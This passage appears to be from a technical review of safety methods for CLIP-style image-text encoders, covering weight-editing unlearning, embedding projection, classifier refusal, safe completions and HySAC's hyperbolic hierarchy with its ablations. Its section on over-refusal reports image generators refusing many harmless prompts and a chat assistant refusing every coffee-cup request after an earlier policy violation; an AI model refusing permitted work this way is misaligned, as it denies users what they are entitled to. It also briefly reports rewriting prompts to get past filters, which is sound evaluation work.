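Unsafe-to-safe recall mixes up safety and accuracy, as D'Incà and colleagues also observe. Their alternative, SafeGround, compares items within one ViSU set of four. A caption passes if it is more similar to the safe image than to the unsafe one, and an image passes if it is more similar to the safe caption than to the unsafe one. One score for the set requires both the safe caption and the safe image to pass. Three similar scores cover the two unsafe inputs, the two captions, and the two images. The strictest,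 the group score, requires all four items to pass.

The table gives the share of yes answers, in percent, and the average accuracy on 17 image classification datasets.

| Model | Safe caption | Unsafe caption | Safe image | Unsafe image | Both safe inputs | All four | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 5.2 | 87.4 | 7.6 | 67.5 | 1.2 | 72.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 50.1 | 19.0 | 81.5 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 6.4 | 54.2 |
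| UWM | 71.2 | 11.7 | 91.4 | 20.5 | 67.8 | 4.5 | 61.3 |

Given a harmless caption and a choice between the matching photograph and its unsafe counterpart, plain CLIP picks the unsafe one about 27% of the time, while Safe-CLIP picks it half the time. Safe-CLIP's safety training therefore made results less safe for people who had asked for nothing unsafe.

D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. A more specific cause may be that Safe-CLIP's losses make safe and unsafe pictures overlap, which would produce a score of about 50%. That can't be the only cause, though, since an unsafe caption still matches the unsafe picture better 81% of the time. Judging by the number alone would also somewhat overestimate the damage to users, because ViSU's reviewers found about a quarter of its "unsafe" images harmless.

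The paper's abstract attributes the problem to training-based methods in general, but the comparison included only one, Safe-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP and HySAC use different losses and could behave differently.

The group score means little without the classification scores, because a badly damaged encoder can do well on it. A set passes only if, of the four possible pairings, the safe caption and safe image are the most similar and the unsafe caption and unsafe image are the least similar. If the similarities were random numbers, one set in twelve (8.3%) would pass, which is better than any model in the table.

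UWM keeps CLIP's behaviour on safe inputs almost unchanged, as intended, but it removes little of the unsafe behaviour. The model still ranks the unsafe image above the safe one for 88% of unsafe captions. Recall at 1 for retrieving safe images from unsafe captions rises only from 2.1% to 3.5%, compared with 7.9% for Safe-CLIP in the same tests.

Flipping the weights also harmed the rest of the model. Accuracy on a dataset of aircraft fell from 32.6% to 11.3%, and on flowers from 79.3% to 52.3%. Neither subject has anything to do with violence or nudity, so the flipped weights evidently affected other abilities too. D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that a single weight may encode overlapping knowledge, which is a problem for the idea of cutting out the unsafe part. When they dropped the 2% rule and selected weights by the ratio alone, the group score rose to 13.0%, but recall at 1 from safe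 images to their captions fell to 16.2%, against 32.0% for standard UWM and 39.8% for CLIP.

Yousaf and colleagues dismiss UWM, saying it offers limited safety gains and generalises poorly across tasks. The first criticism seems right, but the second is a little harsh, because UWM had some effect, although often a small one, on most of the models D'Incà and colleagues tried. With UWM, CoCa, another image-text model, ranked the safe image first for 5.6% of unsafe captions, up from 4.5%. In LLaVA, UWM reduced the share of unsafe descriptions of ViSU's images from 31.7% to 21.9%. Safe-CLIP's encoder reduced it to 8.0%, and applying UWM to that encoder reduced it further to 3.5%, so weight editing may be more useful as an addition to redirection than as an alternative to it.

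*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits CLIP in larger and more readable units. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of weights W into a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ, writes to one output direction uᵢ, and has a strength σᵢ. A language model rates how closely each part relates to seven categories of unsafe content. The program sets the strength to 0 if the relation is strong and to −1 if it is moderate; the latter pushes the embedding away from the unsafe region.

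A developer can inspect such a list of parts before deleting anything, which isn't possible with thousands of scattered weights. Oddly, though, the moderately related parts get the harsher treatment. A part only moderately related to violence probably encodes something else too, and a negative strength reverses that as well.

### Projecting a concept out of an embedding

Projection leaves the model alone and edits each query's embedding. The developer first needs a direction that stands for the unsafe concept, for example the average embedding of unsafe captions minus the average embedding of safe ones. Scaled to length one, this is the vector u. For a query embedding q, the program measures how far q extends along u and subtracts that amount:

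q′ = q − (q · u) u

The new vector, q′, is at right angles to u, so it contains no part of the concept that u captures. The program then scales q′ back to length one.

Take a space with only two coordinates. The vertical one stands for weapons, so u = (0, 1). The horizontal one stands for the setting, with indoor scenes on the positive side and outdoor scenes on the negative side. Suppose the sentence about the gun, the table and the child has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its extent along u is 0.8, so

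q′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 · (0, 1) = (0.6, 0)

which becomes (1, 0) after scaling. The search now returns indoor scenes, and a harmless photograph at (1, 0) beats the picture of the gun at (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of only 0.6. For this query the result is reasonable.

Suppose two queries are almost entirely about a gun, but one hints faintly at an indoor setting, (0.1, 0.995), and the other at an outdoor setting, (−0.1, 0.995). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so plain CLIP treats them as nearly the same request. Projection turns them into (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and scaling turns those into (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These point in opposite directions, so one user gets living rooms and the other gets fields. A query about only the gun would end up at (0, 0), which has no direction, so the search could not rank results.

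Real embeddings have several hundred coordinates, so removing an unsafe concept usually leaves more of the query. The remaining features still determine where the query ends up, and features that hardly mattered before can decide the result. A detailed sentence should keep most of its meaning, but a one-word query may not.

Projection takes little compute, is reversible, and doesn't require a safe counterpart for any query. An operator should apply it only to queries, because if the stored pictures are projected too, the picture of the gun also moves to (1, 0), and the search can no longer separate it from the harmless photograph. The direction u also probably captures more than the unsafe concept. A direction estimated from ViSU might include the difference between human and machine writing, and removing one for blood would probably remove part of "hospital" as well.

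### Refusing with a classifier

For refusal, an operator needs only a classifier in front of the encoder. HyPE could do this job without the rewriting step.

Each refusal is an explicit decision about a particular query, so the operator can log it with the classifier's score, count refusals by category, and let users appeal. Fixed redirection leaves no such record because the encoder processes every query in the same way, without marking any as unsafe. The operator can also easily adjust or replace a classifier that blocks medical searches without retraining the encoder, whereas a new image encoder would require embedding the whole image collection again.

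Some queries have no acceptable neighbour to redirect to. For example, an operator should never return ordinary photographs of children to someone searching for sexual images of children.

Much of the safety of commercial systems comes from refusing requests. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested models that can both read and produce images, and counted an outcome as non-harmful if the system refused or the output got the lowest risk rating. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of its non-harmful outcomes were refusals. The open-source models tested showed no sign of a working filter.

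The main drawback of refusing is false alarms, which can be numerous even at a low error rate because most queries are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 queries are unsafe, and a detector catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which are roughly HyPE's rates on ViSU. It will refuse 98 unsafe queries and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals will be mistakes.

### How often systems refuse harmless requests

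There are no comparable measurements for picture search, but researchers have measured over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) in image generators. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and wrote harmful versions of some of them. They tested five systems on a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones, with smaller samples for the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3. The figures are percentages.

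| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| DALL-E 3 through its programming interface | 18.5 | 57.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 3.0 |

These systems are now old, and the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic because Cheng and colleagues wanted prompts close to the boundary. They kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. Both FLUX and DALL-E 3 refused a harmless request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft.

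Across systems and categories, safer responses to harmful prompts went with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but their table suggests that it depends partly on how good the filter is. DALL-E 3, accessed through its API, refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX. Cheng and colleagues credit this result to a text filter based on a language model.

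The type of filter also affects which harmless requests are refused. FLUX checks the finished image, and it refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about public information on organisations. Some refusals look almost arbitrary. For illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. It refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted the paired prompt, which described real smugglers at a map.

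Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless prompts so that the filters would accept them. For illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusals from 48% to 2%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, compared with 66% in the sexual content category. Rewriting can therefore replace a refusal with a picture of something the user didn't ask for.

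Refusing one request can also lead a system to refuse later ones. *The Violation State* (2026) describes a small test of a chat assistant that generates images. In conversations where an earlier request had broken the content policy, the assistant refused 116 of 120 further image requests, including all 30 requests for a picture of a coffee cup. In fresh conversations, it refused none of 40 requests. A search engine that judges each query on its own wouldn't have this problem, but one that keeps a record of users' behaviour might.

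*Safe responses matter* (2026) attributes over-refusal in multimodal assistants to guardrails that check the input but not what the model would answer. Its detector, OutGuard, uses the model's internal states to assess the output during generation.

Removal is easier in picture search because all the possible outputs exist before the query arrives. If the operator has already screened out the unsafe pictures, the query about the gun returns the safe picture that plain CLIP ranks highest, so the query is redirected without retraining the encoder. The screening has to be accurate, and it doesn't help generators or assistants that use the encoder. But for a search engine with a fixed collection, it is an obvious alternative to compare with Safe-CLIP or HySAC.

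### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has partly moved away from refusal in its text models. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between full compliance and refusal makes safety depend too much on how a request sounds. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical values for igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

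Their alternative trains the model to judge its answer instead of the user's intent. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some safer suggestions. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns the reward

r = h × s

where s, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy, and h, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful it is. Helpfulness includes good alternatives when the model can't safely do what the user asked. With invented numbers, a full answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal that points to a licensed technician and the relevant fire standard might earn 0.6.

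Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the refusal model's on a four-point scale. Much of that difference comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal 1 and a reply with safety education 2.

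The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who didn't know which model was which compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal model's in 30%. OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own models, and the safety figures are close, but they don't suggest that the extra help made the answers more dangerous.

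Models that refuse less readily can mishandle the worst requests. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests assistants on images, found that GPT-5 models gave the most safe completions overall. But in one case, where the user only asked for a description of an image that contained a request for incest-related content, most models refused and GPT-5 answered directly. OpenAI's policy still calls for refusal when users state a clear intent to do harm.

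These results come from models that write text, and only part of the idea carries over to search. A model answering a question about fireworks can leave out the dangerous details, but a search engine has to choose among the pictures it has. Users also learn from a safe completion what the model won't do, while Safe-CLIP and HySAC return a different picture without explanation.

A search engine could combine refusal and redirection by showing a notice that some results were withheld, with redirected pictures below it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes this approach with language models. It doesn't change when a model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. A search engine that did this would again need a detector, which would wrongly flag some queries, but the affected users would at least know why their results looked strange.

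## Does the hierarchy do the redirecting?

On ViSU's test set, HySAC redirects unsafe queries more often than Safe-CLIP. When the query is an unsafe caption and the pool contains both safe and unsafe images, HySAC ranks the paired safe photograph first for 30.5% of queries, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. When the query is an unsafe image, HySAC ranks the paired safe caption first for 42.1%, compared with 19.1% for Safe-CLIP.

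Poppi and colleagues credit the hierarchy for HySAC's gain over Safe-CLIP, and they consider hyperbolic space the natural place for a hierarchy. But HySAC differs from Safe-CLIP in three ways: it places unsafe content below safe content, it uses a curved space, and it moves each query towards the safe region before searching. Any one of these differences, or a combination of them, could produce the gain.

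HySAC has little room left to improve on image queries. Given a safe photograph and only safe captions to search, it ranks the right caption first 48.2% of the time. Given an unsafe image, it ranks the corresponding safe caption first almost as often, even though the pool is twice as large. The drop is larger for text queries, from 49.8% for safe captions to 30.5% for unsafe ones.

HySAC has no special advantage on safe queries. Poppi and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ViSU in hyperbolic space with the losses of MERU and HyCoCLIP, which don't order safe and unsafe content. These versions scored 50.0% and 47.7% on safe captions, about the same as HySAC, but hardly redirected unsafe queries.

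### The ablations

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The table combines the main comparisons from the HySAC paper and its supplement. All figures are unsafe-to-safe recall in percent, and every model except plain CLIP was trained on ViSU.

| Model | Space | From captions, at 1 | From captions, at 10 | From images, at 1 | From images, at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
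| CLIP | ordinary | 2.0 | 24.8 | 4.6 | 32.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | ordinary | 8.0 | 46.9 | 19.1 | 62.9 |
| Safe-CLIP's losses | hyperbolic | 5.1 | 42.1 | 9.8 | 51.7 |
| MERU's losses | hyperbolic | 2.3 | 39.9 | 5.7 | 47.9 |
| HyCoCLIP's losses | hyperbolic | 1.5 | 32.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| HySAC without any entailment terms | hyperbolic | 4.1 | 49.0 | 5.5 | 64.5 |
| HySAC without the safety-entailment term | hyperbolic | 1.4 | 39.1 | 7.4 | 63.7 |
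| HySAC with Euclidean cones | flat | 2.1 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| HySAC | hyperbolic | 30.5 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 73.3 |

The cleanest test of the order removes the safety-entailment term, which places the unsafe caption in the cone of the safe image. Recall at 1 then falls to 1.4% for caption queries and 7.4% for image queries. The space, the data and the other losses stay the same, so the order is necessary within this design.

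The hierarchy seems to help mostly at the very top of the results list, presumably by moving the paired unsafe caption out of first place. Without any entailment terms, the safe caption is already among the first ten results for 64.5% of unsafe images, but it comes first for only 5.5%. The full model raises the first figure by about nine points and the second by about 37.

The ablation doesn't show whether unsafe content has to lie *below* safe content or only at a different distance from the origin. A version that placed unsafe content near the origin and safe content farther out, and used traversal to move queries outwards, would test this. If it worked equally well, distance would be serving as a safety label, and the distinction between general and specific concepts would add little.

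An even simpler comparison would leave CLIP as it is and rank each stored item by

similarity to the query − λ × probability that the item is unsafe

where the probability comes from an ordinary classifier and λ sets how strongly the search avoids unsafe items. HySAC's distances have much the same effect, since traversal penalises stored items that lie too far out. Poppi and colleagues don't report either test.

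SafeR-CLIP also suggests that redirection can be improved without a hierarchy. Yousaf and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on safety and retrieval benchmarks, although it works in CLIP's ordinary space and needs no step at query time.

### The step at query time

Safe-CLIP searches with the query's original embedding, while HySAC moves the embedding before searching. The obvious test is to run HySAC without traversal, but the paper doesn't include that test.

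Poppi and colleagues also used traversal to find unsafe items, as a content moderator might. In that setup, HySAC ranked the paired unsafe image first for 81.1% of unsafe captions, and the paired unsafe caption first for 80.5% of unsafe images. Plain CLIP's rates were 68.4% and 67.1%.

Because 30.5% and 81.1% add up to 111.6%, the two groups of captions must overlap by at least 11.6%. For the captions in both groups, changing the target distance replaced the unsafe image at the top with the safe one. The same calculation gives at least 22.6% for image queries. Both settings used the same encoder, so traversal has an effect of its own.

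It is not known what an unsafe query would return without traversal. The query starts among the unsafe items, so it would probably return mostly those, in which case nearly all the redirection would depend on traversal. Anyone with the test data could check this without any training, because traversal is a separate, optional call in the code that Poppi and colleagues released.

Redirecting requires both the order and the traversal, so it may not make sense to divide the credit between them. Moving the query can't favour safe or unsafe images if both lie at the same distance from the origin. Even if they lie at different distances, the search still favours unsafe images when the query stays among them.

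But this also makes the comparison with Safe-CLIP uneven, because only one of the systems adjusts its queries. A fairer test would give CLIP and Safe-CLIP an adjustment, for example by subtracting the average difference between unsafe and safe captions from each unsafe query. If that closed most of the gap, then adjusting queries in general would explain most of it, and an operator could do that without retraining an encoder.

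### The curved space

Curvature alone doesn't redirect queries. The five hyperbolic versions without the safe-above-unsafe order score between 1.4% and 5.1% from captions and between 5.5% and 9.8% from images. Safe-CLIP's losses worked worse in hyperbolic space than in ordinary space.

It is harder to tell whether the order needs curved space. Poppi and colleagues trained a flat version of HySAC with the same settings, and it scored 2.1% from captions and 0.0% from images. They think this shows the benefit of hyperbolic space, but several signs suggest that the flat model failed for other reasons.

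In ordinary retrieval, the model without the hierarchy ranked the right photograph first for 32.8% of safe captions, compared with 36.8% for the original CLIP, even though fine-tuning on ViSU improved every hyperbolic version in the table. Given an unsafe image, it ranked the safe caption in the top ten 0.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the original CLIP and 0.1% for random guessing. Lacking a hierarchy should not make a model worse than CLIP, so something else must have gone wrong.

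The cones are one suspect. In flat space, the half-angle of the cone at a concept x is

ω(x) = arcsin( K / ‖x‖ )

and Poppi and colleagues kept K at 0.1. At a distance of 0.5 from the origin, this gives a half-angle of 11.5 degrees. A hyperbolic cone at about the same distance is twice as wide at curvature 1, and fully open at the curvature of 0.1 that related models reached. The flat model therefore had to satisfy a much stricter condition.

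The flat cones come from *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chou and Alam, 2024), but the settings differ. Chou and Alam set K to 0.3 and found training stable with entailment loss weights of up to 0.2, whereas HySAC gives its entailment terms a weight of 1. Chou and Alam also trained with squared distances, which worked better for them than plain distances.

Traversal may not have worked at all in the flat version. According to the supplement, training used CLIP's standard loss, which compares items by cosine similarity. If the search also ranked items by cosine or by a plain dot product, shortening the query would not have changed the order of the results. The formula for the target distance also divides by the curvature, which is zero in flat space, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced it.

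A flat HySAC might still fail. A useful test would match the cone widths, tune the weight of the entailment terms, rank items by distance, and choose a target distance that suits the flat model. Without such a test, the published comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of curvature.

### Cone width and single training runs

Poppi and colleagues trained HySAC with seven values of η, which multiplies the half-angle of every cone. The columns show recall at 1, in percent.

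| η | Safe caption to image | Safe image to caption | Unsafe caption to safe image | Unsafe image to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 47.1 | 43.3 | 28.5 | 41.4 |
| 1 (HySAC) | 49.8 | 48.2 | 30.5 | 42.1 |
| 1.25 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.75 | 51.7 | 50.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

Redirection from images seems to be either on or off, rather than changing gradually with width. Its score is about 42% for two settings and below 7% for the other five, whereas a gradual effect would give neighbouring rows similar scores. At 1.25 times the normal width, redirection still partly works from captions (20.1%) but not from images (3.6%).

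The results for the wide cones make some sense if the cones were already fully open, because wider ones would no longer require unsafe items to lie farther out. At 1.5, the entailment terms should have very little effect. The scores are consistent with this, since 4.0% and 6.6% are close to the 4.1% and 5.5% of the version without those terms.

The results for narrow cones are harder to explain. Narrower cones should enforce the order more strictly, yet redirection from images collapses at 0.5 and 0.25. The narrowest setting also beats 0.5 in every column, and the theory doesn't predict a dip in the middle.

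Traversal may explain some of this, because its target distance is very sensitive to where the safe items lie. At a curvature of 0.1, the formula works well for safe items at a mean distance of 0.53. But if narrower cones had pushed those items out to 0.7, the formula would send queries to 0.94, well beyond them. The model could then have learned the right order and still scored badly. The supplement doesn't mention adjusting the formula for each setting.

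The other possible explanation is chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with identical settings can give different results. The supplement gives one result per setting and no error bars, so a reader can't tell whether 1.25 is a bad width or that run was unlucky.

Nobody knows how reliably a developer who repeated HySAC's training would get a model that redirects, and there is reason to worry because the main result disappeared after a modest change to one setting. The main result itself is unlikely to be a fluke, since the run at 0.75 came close to it on both kinds of query. The test set is also large enough that sampling error on a score of 30.5% is only about 1.3 points either way, with 5,000 queries.

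Repeated training runs have already mattered in this field. Kim and colleagues trained base-size hyperbolic models three times each and checked whether specific concepts lay farther out than their parent concepts. Individual runs sometimes showed this, but no positive result held across all three runs of any model. At HySAC's reported training time, three runs each of the full model, the version without the safety-entailment term and a well-tuned flat version would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a university group.

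### Does a hierarchy need hyperbolic space?

The dispute over hyperbolic embeddings predates HySAC. As Chou and Alam recount, Nickel and Kiela found that hyperbolic embeddings represented WordNet, a large tree of English nouns, better than flat ones did. Bansal and Benton later found that flat embeddings became competitive once researchers removed an unnecessary limit on their length. That limit had caused at least part of the hyperbolic advantage, and a handicap in HySAC's flat version may likewise have caused at least part of HySAC's advantage over it.

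The argument for hyperbolic space starts from the mathematical fact, which *PHyCLIP* (2025) relies on, that even a two-dimensional hyperbolic plane can hold a tree with very little distortion. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats the common view that CLIP's Euclidean geometry limits how well it represents hierarchy, and Maljkovic and colleagues describe hyperbolic space as an emerging preference for structured embeddings. There is also some experimental evidence. In a 2024 study that Kim and colleagues discuss, Ibrahimi and colleagues found that released hyperbolic models handled ambiguity and recognised unfamiliar kinds of input better than CLIP did.

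Chou and Alam tested the claim by training three models of the same size on about 12 million image-text pairs: CLIP, MERU and a flat model, EuCLIP. EuCLIP doesn't scale its embeddings to length one, and it uses flat entailment cones. It classified 35.2% of ImageNet's pictures correctly, compared with 34.7% for CLIP and 33.8% for MERU. Its average over 38 datasets was also the highest, at 35.8%, compared with 34.9% for CLIP and 34.2% for MERU. Training EuCLIP moved texts towards the origin and images away from it, as in MERU.

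The experiment shows that a flat space can represent this simple hierarchy. EuCLIP's small lead over MERU isn't strong evidence that flat space is better, because Chou and Alam tuned EuCLIP's settings and mostly used MERU's as published. They did this even though they had found that squared distances also improve hyperbolic models.

It also shows that the problem in CLIP comes from scaling every embedding to the same length, not from using a flat space, so the usual description is slightly inaccurate. Poppi and colleagues conflate the two when they blame Euclidean embeddings for the failure of hierarchies in standard models.

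Byrman and colleagues ran the fairest comparison so far, because they matched the width of the flat cones to that of the hyperbolic ones after training. The flat models then placed each type of item at almost the same distance from the origin as their hyperbolic counterparts did. In 40 comparisons that scored mistakes by the WordNet distance between the right and wrong answers, the flat model did better in 30, the hyperbolic model did better in nine, and one was a tie, though the differences were small. Byrman and colleagues criticize current practice but still expect hyperbolic models to improve a good deal with better training methods.

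Ordinary CLIP also captures some hierarchy without being trained to. Kim and colleagues took the names of 100 everyday classes and compared the angles between their embeddings with the distances between the classes in WordNet. The correlation was 0.37 for CLIP and between 0.46 and 0.49 for the released hyperbolic models of the same size, so the hyperbolic models captured more of the tree. But adding the embeddings' distances from the origin explained at most another 0.3% of the variation, so nearly all of the structure was in the angles, which flat space also has.

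Another test used broad queries, made by averaging the embeddings of all the classes under a concept such as "animal". HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP reached an average precision of about 0.33, while MERU and CLIP stayed below 0.2. Like HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, MERU is hyperbolic, but it doesn't train on image regions and the phrases that describe them. This suggests that the gain comes from the extra training data, though Kim and colleagues caution that the models differ in other ways.

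HySAC may be a similar case. It is the only model in its paper that receives an explicit signal that unsafe items should lie farther out, and that signal could produce the redirection in almost any space with a centre.

Hyperbolic space suits trees that branch repeatedly, but HySAC trains on chains of four items that hardly branch. A flat space with several hundred dimensions has plenty of directions in which to lay out such chains. A well-tuned flat version of HySAC would probably redirect about as well as the hyperbolic one, but nobody has trained one.

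### Is unsafe content a specific case of safe content?

HySAC's order assumes that unsafe content is a special case of safe content, which is true of the brawl in the park but not of the gun and the cake. ViSU makes this assumption look natural because a language model wrote each unsafe caption by editing a safe one. Poppi and colleagues describe the unsafe items as "specific cases or modified versions" of the safe ones, but a modified version isn't always a specific case. Adding "with a bloody knife" to "a man slicing bread" produces a special case. Changing "bread" to "his arm" produces a sibling, since a man slicing his arm isn't slicing bread. The siblings' parent would be "a man slicing something", which isn't in the dataset.

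HySAC's four separate peaks in distance from the origin don't confirm the premise either. Training pushed items labelled unsafe outwards, so a typical unsafe caption lies farther out than almost any safe photograph, related or not. The cones also constrain direction, but the contrastive terms already give paired items similar directions. The sentence about the gun can therefore end up in the cone of the photograph of the cake without the model having learned that one is a case of the other. To detect real entailment, researchers would have to compare different kinds of true pairs, such as additions and replacements.

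An unsafe scene may also have several safe parents. Yousaf and colleagues give two good replacements for the gun sentence, a child at a table with food and a child at a table beside some stacked items. A picture of a child with a gun is a case of both "child" and "gun", but in a tree each concept has only one parent. *PHyCLIP* raises a related difficulty, that a single hyperbolic space may be unable to represent combinations of concepts, whereas the older order embeddings in flat space can. When traversal moves a query straight towards the origin, the query's direction stays fixed, so the search favours whichever parent is closest to that line.

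Detail can also make content safer. "A gun in a museum case" is more specific than "a gun", and "a surgeon's incision" is more specific than "a wound". An ordinary hierarchy would place the longer phrases farther from the origin. If the operator counts the museum and the operating theatre as safe, HySAC's order requires the longer phrases to be closer to the origin than the shorter ones. A single distance can't represent both how specific a concept is and how unsafe it is when the more specific concept is the safer one. This conflict rarely appears in ViSU, because its edits almost always turn a safe caption into an unsafe one.

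Some unsafe concepts have no useful safe parent. The parent of a racist slogan might be "a slogan" or "some text", which is too vague to help. A good response to a query about suicide methods would be information about where to get help, which isn't a more general form of the query. Even an obvious parent may be an unacceptable substitute. For example, a search for sexual images of children should not return ordinary photographs of children.

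The published results can't show how much these cases matter, because every unsafe query in ViSU has a safe partner. Poppi and colleagues break recall down into seven categories, and HySAC's scores from captions range from 42.5% for violence to 66.5% for self-harm. All seven are above the overall score of 30.5%, most likely because each category had its own smaller pool of images. A large category would then be harder than a small one regardless of subject, so the breakdown doesn't show which kinds of unsafe content lack a good safe parent. Finding out would require a test set that includes queries with no safe partner, and human judgements of what the system should return for them.

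## Are the safe results relevant, and what does redirection cost?

In ViSU, every unsafe image is synthetic and every unsafe query has a safe partner, whereas a real picture collection contains unsafe photographs and may have nothing that suits a given query. Poppi and colleagues therefore also tested HySAC, Safe-CLIP and plain CLIP on real photographs from NudeNet, pornographic web addresses and SMID, the three sources the Safe-CLIP team used.

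### Searching real unsafe photographs

The researchers used ViSU's 5,000 unsafe captions to search each mixture of 1,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe images. They also used the unsafe photographs to search a mixture of unsafe ViSU captions and 10,000 safe LAION captions. The table shows the percentage of searches whose first result was safe. The last column follows from the sizes of the mixtures, assuming that the caption mixture included all 5,000 unsafe captions.

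| Query | Source of photographs | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption | NudeNet | 78.2 | 92.6 | 96.2 | 90.9 |
| Unsafe caption | Web addresses | 79.7 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| Unsafe caption | SMID | 55.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 90.9 |
| Unsafe photograph | NudeNet | 33.3 | 75.2 | 84.4 | 66.7 |
| Unsafe photograph | Web addresses | 44.0 | 76.4 | 95.1 | 66.7 |
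| Unsafe photograph | SMID | 59.1 | 65.6 | 97.9 | 66.7 |

HySAC does better than Safe-CLIP in five of the six rows. The exception is the search for SMID photographs with unsafe captions, where HySAC returned an unsafe photograph first for 19.9% of captions and Safe-CLIP for 16.6%. Both did worse than a random pick, which would return an unsafe photograph 9.1% of the time. Both models weaken the association between violent captions and violent photographs, but neither removes it.

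HySAC's largest lead, 97.9% against 65.6%, is in the search that uses photographs as queries. The unsafe items in that search are ViSU captions, written by the same language model as HySAC's training captions. HySAC has learned to place such sentences far from the origin, so traversal skips them. When the query is a caption, the items to avoid are real photographs, which look different from the synthetic images in its training data. There, HySAC leads by only 3.6 points on NudeNet and 1.3 points on the web images, and it trails by 3.3 points on SMID. The caption queries probably better indicate how HySAC would handle an unfamiliar picture collection.

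None of these percentages measures whether the safe result was relevant to the query. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that moving a query towards safety may make the results less relevant, but say they did not measure this for lack of paired real data.

That is a good reason when the query is a photograph, but not when it is a caption, because every unsafe caption in ViSU is already paired with a safe photograph. The researchers could have added those 5,000 photographs to the pool and measured how often each one ranked first against real unsafe pictures. They could also have asked people to rate a few hundred results.

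The Safe-CLIP paper at least shows some examples. For one unsafe photograph, CLIP's first caption described a girl in lingerie, while Safe-CLIP's described a blonde girl listening to music on headphones. For another, CLIP returned a caption about a sex worker and a client in a parking lot, while Safe-CLIP returned "Harley Davidson belt inspection". Poppi and colleagues write that Safe-CLIP preserves the context of the query, but the second example supports this only if the photograph showed a motorcycle. The set of captions searched may be part of the problem. LAION's captions are text that happened to accompany pictures on the web, and 10,000 of them may not include a good match.

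### Three papers, three scores for plain CLIP

Plain CLIP's score on NudeNet varies widely between the Safe-CLIP, HySAC and SafeR-CLIP papers, and the results for the other sources help explain why. The table shows the percentage of CLIP's first results that were unsafe. The HySAC paper reports the share that were safe, so its figures have been converted.

| Query | Source of photographs | Safe-CLIP paper | HySAC paper | SafeR-CLIP paper |
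|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption | NudeNet | 57.1 | 21.8 | 99.6 |
| Unsafe caption | Web addresses | 55.2 | 20.3 | 98.8 |
| Unsafe caption | SMID | 47.8 | 44.8 | 97.0 |
| Unsafe photograph | NudeNet | 65.6 | 66.7 | 94.1 |
| Unsafe photograph | Web addresses | 57.4 | 56.0 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe photograph | SMID | 41.4 | 40.9 | 96.3 |

The Safe-CLIP and HySAC papers agree to within three points in four rows and differ by about 35 points in the other two. The choice of captions explains this pattern well, because the Safe-CLIP team matched them to each image source and the HySAC team didn't. Matching changes little for SMID because it keeps the eighteen categories other than sex and nudity, which make up about 90% of the captions. It matters much more for NudeNet, where it keeps only the captions that concern sex or nudity, about 500 of the 5,000.

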